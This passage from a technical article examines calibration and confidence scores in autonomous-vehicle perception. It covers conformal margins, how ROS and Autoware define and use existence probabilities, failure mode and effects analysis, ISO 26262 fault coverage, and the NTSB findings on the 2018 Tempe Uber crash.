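The example with 99 errors leaves out objects that the detector missed, because they have no box to measure. Enlarging the other boxes doesn't help unless one of them is next to the missed object. Mei and colleagues count missed objects by keeping the 15 most likely boxes in each view, whatever their scores, and requiring the enlarged boxes together to cover every visible chair. If there is no box near a chair, that room's error may be several metres. A detector that misses chairs in more than 15% of rooms would therefore produce a margin too large to use.

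Another option is to bound the share of missed objects directly, as *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) does. Its guarantee doesn't penalise false detections, such as a moon labelled as a kite, and a vehicle that braked for all of them would make little progress. Inconsistent labels can also break the guarantee. In that paper's images, people had sometimes labelled books one by one and sometimes as a block, and had labelled a statue as a person. This approach also can't recover objects that have no box at any score, as happened in the tests in real bad weather.

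### When new cases differ from the old ones

The changes in weather and place that undo recalibration also break exchangeability, and the margin does not show when this has happened. Kim and Kim calibrated margins in simulation to cover 90% of unsafe cells. The margins covered 96% in held-out tunnel data but only 88% in held-out caves. To handle smoke, they group situations by how many laser pulses return compared with what the map predicts, which needs no labels, and use a separate margin for each group. In recordings with real smoke, this gave coverage close to 90% in every group. A single margin gave 87% in the thickest smoke, although chance could explain that shortfall. Grouping helps only with conditions that appear in the calibration data.

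Adaptive variants adjust the margin during use. A simple version widens it by 9 cm after each miss and narrows it by 1 cm after each success, so the margin stays level over time only if 10% of predictions miss. These variants don't require exchangeability, but their guarantee is weaker because it covers only the average miss rate over a long run, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes for one such method, AdaptNC. Ten misses in a row at the edge of a fog bank, followed by 90 successes, would satisfy it. The robot also has to find out soon after each prediction whether it was right. It can easily check a pedestrian's predicted position one second later, but it may not discover that it failed to detect a chair until it hits the chair.

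People and other vehicles are harder to handle than chairs because they react to the robot. If wider margins make it drive more cautiously, pedestrians may cross in front of it more often, and the recorded errors no longer apply. Testing every viewpoint in advance cannot solve this, and Mei and colleagues limit their guarantee to static obstacles. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) repeats the calibration with the updated robot until the margins and the other agents' behaviour settle. In simulations with two or three agents, this raised success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods. The paper proves that the process settles under certain conditions, but whether they hold depends on how strongly the other agents react.

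*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) instead widens the margin before each change to the planner. The extra width is the size of the change multiplied by an upper bound on how strongly people react to it. If a new planner changes the robot's speed by at most 0.2 m/s, and each 1 m/s of change shifts people's paths by at most 1.5 m, the margin grows by 0.3 m. The guarantee depends on that bound, so if an engineer underestimates how strongly people react, the margin will be too small.

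## Confidence fields in vehicle software, safety standards and the Tempe crash

Detectors, trackers and planners often come from different teams or suppliers, and their programs exchange detections as messages in an agreed format. A developer would check that format's definition to find out what a confidence value means. Automatic emergency braking, for example, usually needs a confidence or probability of existence for each tracked object, according to *A confidence measure for vehicle tracking based on a generalization of Bayes* (Altendorfer and Matzka). Bóka, Lindenmaier and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Sensor Model-Based Object Existence Probability Fusion for Automotive Track-to-Track Fusion*, describe systems that merge the existence probabilities from several sensors to start tracks and suppress false ones.

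### What the message definitions specify

To use a score as a probability, a developer needs to know what event it refers to, which boxes count as correct, under what conditions it holds and how closely it matches measured frequencies. A score of 0.8 might mean an 80% chance that a person stands within 2 m of the box's centre, or that the box overlaps a labelled person by at least half. It might also hold only in daylight.

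The Robot Operating System (ROS), an open-source framework for robot software, has general-purpose messages for detections. Its *ObjectHypothesis* message defines the score as the object's "probability or confidence value", by convention between 0 and 1, but its *Classification* and *Detection2D* messages label these values class probabilities. One developer can therefore comply with the definition by filling the field with raw softmax scores, and another can read "class probabilities" and multiply those scores in a Bayesian filter.

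The table compares this score with fields in three other messages. ROS's *ObjectClassification* describes a message from Autoware, an open-source driving system, and ROS's *ContinentalArs548Object* describes one for a Continental radar. Open Simulation Interface's *osi3::RadarDetection Struct Reference* describes one from a data format for simulated driving.

| Message | Field | Definition | Range |
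|---|---|---|---|
| General ROS detection | Score | "probability or confidence value" | 0 to 1 |
| Autoware object class | Probability | "classification probability" | 0 to 1 |
| Continental radar object | Existence probability | none | 0 to 100 |
| Simulated radar detection | Existence probability | existence of the detection, "not based on history" | 0 to 1 |

None of the four gives a matching rule, the conditions or a required calibration. Autoware's developers added the range to its field only in April 2026, according to the changelog of ROS's *autoware_perception_msgs* (2026).

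The simulation format comes closest to a usable definition. The definition excludes history, which makes sense because a tracker that adds up evidence over time would otherwise count earlier frames twice. But it also excludes "past experience with similar detections". Taken literally, that rules out recalibration, which relies on this experience. According to a further note, the value should be used as a confidence measure, with higher values for more confidence. Any score that rises with the true probability would meet this description.

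The *Classification* message also lets the sender leave out classes below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.1 and a network gives "lamp post" 0.92 and "pedestrian" 0.08, the message includes only the lamp post. In the earlier braking example, the car should brake if the probability of a pedestrian exceeds about 0.001, so the message would omit a probability 80 times that high.

### From a score to an existence probability in Autoware

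The documentation for *lidar_centerpoint*, a lidar detector in Autoware, listed as a known limitation that the field for existence probability holds the network's classification confidence, "not probability". Autoware's code passes this score to the tracker without that caveat.

The tracker accepts up to 12 detectors, each on its own input channel. According to Autoware's *multi_object_tracker*, each channel has a setting for whether the tracker trusts that channel's existence probabilities, and the default is yes. Autoware's *Perception component design* gives three steps for adding a detector: publish the detections, connect them to a channel and set what the tracker can trust. The steps do not include measuring calibration, and the developer can only choose yes or no, even though the probabilities may be slightly or badly wrong.

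Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design* covers version 2.0.0, in which the camera-only detector BEVDet sends its boxes to a channel named after a different network, StreamPETR. The tracker relies on that channel's existence probabilities and lets the channel start new tracks. BEVDet passes on every box with a score of at least 0.2, compared with 0.35 for the default lidar detector. The design includes a plan for a high-confidence threshold to reduce false positives from camera-only detectors, but version 2.0.0 doesn't apply one. The setting that makes the tracker rely on these probabilities belongs to the channel, so it stays the same when a developer replaces the network with one whose scores have a different scale.

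CodeScene (2026), a code-analysis service, reproduces the line that updates a track's existence probability, as it stood after a change in August 2025. The tracker multiplies the detection's existence probability by a constant for true detections. It passes the product to an update function, along with a second constant for false detections. If that function applies Bayes' rule, as its inputs suggest, the update is

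new odds = old odds × (score × t) / f

where t is the probability of a detection if the object exists and f the probability if it doesn't. The formula uses the score as part of a likelihood, but a calibrated score is a posterior.

If t is 0.9 and f is 0.2, a detection scored 0.35 multiplies the odds by 1.6, and ten of them raise an even chance to 99%. But if half of the detector's boxes are real and the 0.35 is calibrated, each of these detections is evidence against an object and should multiply the odds by 0.54. At the top of the range, raising the score from 0.90 to 0.99 only raises the multiplier from 4.1 to 4.5, so overconfidence there does little harm in a single frame. With constants like these, the result depends more on how often the detector reports an object than on its scores.

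The August 2025 change also lengthened the half-life of the existence probability from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. After half a second of decay, a track that started at 0.90 is now at 0.45 instead of 0.28. According to its title, the change was meant to lose fewer tracks. The developers also turned off trust in the existence probabilities of input channels, a setting that CodeScene's *Delta analysis* dates to March 2025, and set a minimum for covariances in the matching step. That minimum addresses the problem in the Kalman filter example, where too small a variance made the gate reject genuine detections.

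These are sensible repairs for a tracker, but they tune the existence probability to produce good tracks. A planner would need that probability to match how often the objects exist, and the repairs don't ensure this.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a standard method for finding such problems before a system goes into use. For each part of the system, engineers write down what it should do, how and why it could fail, and what would happen if it did. They then rate the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of noticing the failure in time, usually from 1 to 10. They multiply the three ratings to rank the failures.

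The table shows one row of such an analysis, written vertically. It uses the earlier example of two sensors that each return 0.97 when 0.85 would be correct. The ratings are invented.

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Part and function | Pedestrian detector: reports boxes with scores |
| Failure mode | Score too high: 0.97 for boxes that are correct 85% of the time |
| Causes | Overfitting, new weather or places, a changed duplicate-removal limit |
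| Effect on the detector | None visible: same boxes, same ranking |
| Effect on the fusion step | Computes a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm; the real chance is 1 in 33 |
| Effect on the vehicle | Brakes hard for an empty spot; fails to brake if the high score belongs to a wrong class such as "lamp post" |
| Existing check | Average precision on a test set |
| Severity × likelihood × difficulty of noticing | 9 × 6 × 9 = 486 |
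| Action | Test the calibration of the fused probability in each driving condition |
| Rating after the action | 9 × 6 × 3 = 162 |

An analysis of one component at a time can easily leave this row out. The detector team meets its accuracy target, but average precision doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. The fusion team tests its program on simulated measurements with known error rates, and the program computes the right posterior every time. Both test reports are correct, but neither team lists the false assumption that a score of 0.97 means a 97% probability. Calibrating the detector alone may not be enough either, since maps from calibrated images were still overconfident.

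One remedy is to give the interface its own row and a written definition that somebody is responsible for testing. For a pedestrian detector, it could read as follows:

- **Event and matching rule:** a person's centre is within 1 m of the box's centre.
- **Boxes covered:** those that remain after duplicate removal, up to 50 m away.
- **Conditions:** daylight without rain or snow, on roads where about 10% of candidate boxes contain a person.
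- **Calibration:** in every score range, the odds are within a factor of 1.5 of those measured on held-out drives.

The tolerance applies to the odds because the fusion step multiplies them.

### Uncertainty as a fault detector

Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, try to connect network uncertainty to ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles. Under the standard, engineers start from hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and derive requirements for its parts, with four levels of rigour from A to D. They stress that only the whole system can be safe or unsafe, so no technique can make a neural network safe in isolation.

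One proposal is to use uncertainty to detect faults while the car is driving. The engineer lists specific faults, such as a pedestrian mistaken for a car, then chooses an uncertainty threshold that should catch them. The threshold is judged by its diagnostic coverage, an ISO 26262 measure of the share of faults a mechanism detects. If 100 of 1,000 detections are wrong and 60 of those have scores below 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 has a coverage of 60%. The engineer also has to decide how the vehicle should react to a detected fault.

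Aravantinos and Schlicht consider this more promising than validating the uncertainty values themselves. A fault is either present or not, so for this purpose nobody needs to know what 0.7 means. This reasoning works for a component that only compares the score with a threshold, but not for Bayesian fusion or a chance constraint, which use the value itself. If a retrained network doubles all its logits and the engineer moves the threshold to match, coverage stays at 60%, but the fusion step receives the square of the original odds.

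Coverage also falls if the engineer leaves the threshold at 0.7, because a wrong detection that used to score 0.65 now scores 0.78 and passes. The engineer has to judge coverage together with the false-alarm rate, because a threshold close to 1 catches nearly every fault by flagging nearly every detection.

Aravantinos and Schlicht also mention using uncertainty to decide between components that contradict each other, but leave this for later work. Calibration matters a great deal for this use because without it, the most overconfident component tends to dominate the result, as happened when Oksuz and colleagues pooled three detectors.

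Safety engineering distinguishes random failures, which are typical of hardware, from systematic ones, which are typical of software and recur whenever the conditions do. Aravantinos and Schlicht also argue that neural networks are software but fail more like hardware, because two almost identical images can give different results and nobody can predict which will fail. This comparison is a good reason to measure failure rates statistically, but a weaker basis for relying on redundancy, which helps much less when the parts fail on the same inputs. If two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians independently, both miss 0.01% of them. If half of each detector's misses are the same people in dark clothing, both miss at least 0.5%.

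ISO 21448 covers hazards that come from the limits of a function that works as designed. An overconfident network can create such a hazard while running exactly as its developers trained it. Newer documents deal more directly with autonomy and AI. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles. Under UL 4600, developers of autonomous products write a safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. The safety case could include the interface definition above as a claim, with the results from held-out drives as evidence.

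### Objects that have no score

When a detector misses a pedestrian, it produces no box and therefore no confidence score to calibrate. *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View* (Kängsepp and Kull, 2022) proposes that perception software should also report the probability that an area ahead contains an undetected object. A planner could then slow the vehicle in fog even if the software has detected nothing.

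They tested the idea with FIERY, a network that turns images from six cameras into a map of the ground seen from above. Each cell of the map is 0.5 m wide and has a probability that a pedestrian covers it. They trained the network on nuScenes and computed the new probability in four steps:

1. Take the area of 10 × 20 m in front of the car.
2. Remove the cells that belong to detected pedestrians.
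3. Add up the probabilities of the remaining cells and allow for the size of a pedestrian, who typically covers five cells.
4. Recalibrate the result on held-out frames.

Adding probabilities is a reasonable shortcut when they are small. If two independent cells have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being occupied, the chance that at least one is occupied is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), which is almost exactly p₁ + p₂ when both are small. The table gives the ECE, as a fraction, at different stages of correction.

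| Probability | No correction | Cells recalibrated | Final probability recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detected pedestrian is real | 0.184 | 0.110 | 0.018 |
| The area ahead contains an undetected pedestrian | 0.011 | 0.069 | 0.003 |

Recalibrating the cells made the second probability much worse, although it reduced the cells' ECE from 0.00035 to 0.000013. Tiny errors add up over the area's 800 cells. If each cell's probability is 0.0004 too high, the sum is 0.32 too high, or 0.064 after dividing by five. Such errors probably arise because the correction uses only a cell's score, and a cell on the road is less likely to contain a pedestrian than a cell on the pavement with the same score.

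A low ECE like the final 0.003 is easy to achieve when the event is very rare. The test had only 30 undetected pedestrians in 4,096 frames, so at most 0.7% of frames contained one. A program that reported 0.7% for every frame would also have an ECE of nearly zero, and with the losses in the earlier braking example it would make the car brake all the time. Kängsepp and Kull describe their probabilities as too high for safe driving and say that more data are necessary. They leave unfamiliar conditions for future research, although poor visibility is the main reason to want these probabilities.

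Autoware gives its planner some protection against missed objects. The planner receives the laser points from obstacles as well as the list of detected objects, so a pedestrian the network missed may still appear as a group of points. It also receives a grid map of blind spots from which someone could emerge. Neither output gives the probability that the detector has missed someone in plain view.

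### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash describes a failure between components that involved class labels rather than calibration.

The vehicle's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was then roughly 110 m away, travelling at about 20 m/s, and hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 m. Over the next four seconds, the system reclassified her several times as "vehicle", "other" or "bicycle". It could not classify her as a pedestrian because she was not near a crosswalk.

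Each time the class changed, the system stopped using the pedestrian's earlier positions to predict her path. Without that history, it predicted that she was standing still or moving along her lane, when she was crossing the road. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but it was designed to wait one second before braking, to avoid braking for false alarms, which left 0.2 seconds.

Temperature scaling would not have helped, because it never changes which class has the highest score. The labels would have changed at the same moments, and the system would have discarded the same history. A predictor that took all the class probabilities as input might have performed better, but the simplest fix was to keep the object's past positions regardless of its label.

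The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the safety driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers among the contributing factors. The NTSB did not include miscalibrated confidence in its finding, so the crash is not evidence of harm from overconfident scores.

A change of label can still interrupt a track in current software. Autoware runs its pedestrian and bicycle models side by side, so a track can switch between those two classes. But its documented default table lets a detection continue a track only within one of three groups: unknown objects; cars, trucks, buses and trailers; and motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians. If a detector labelled a person as a car, then as unknown, then as a bicycle, the tracker could not join the three detections into one track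 under these rules.
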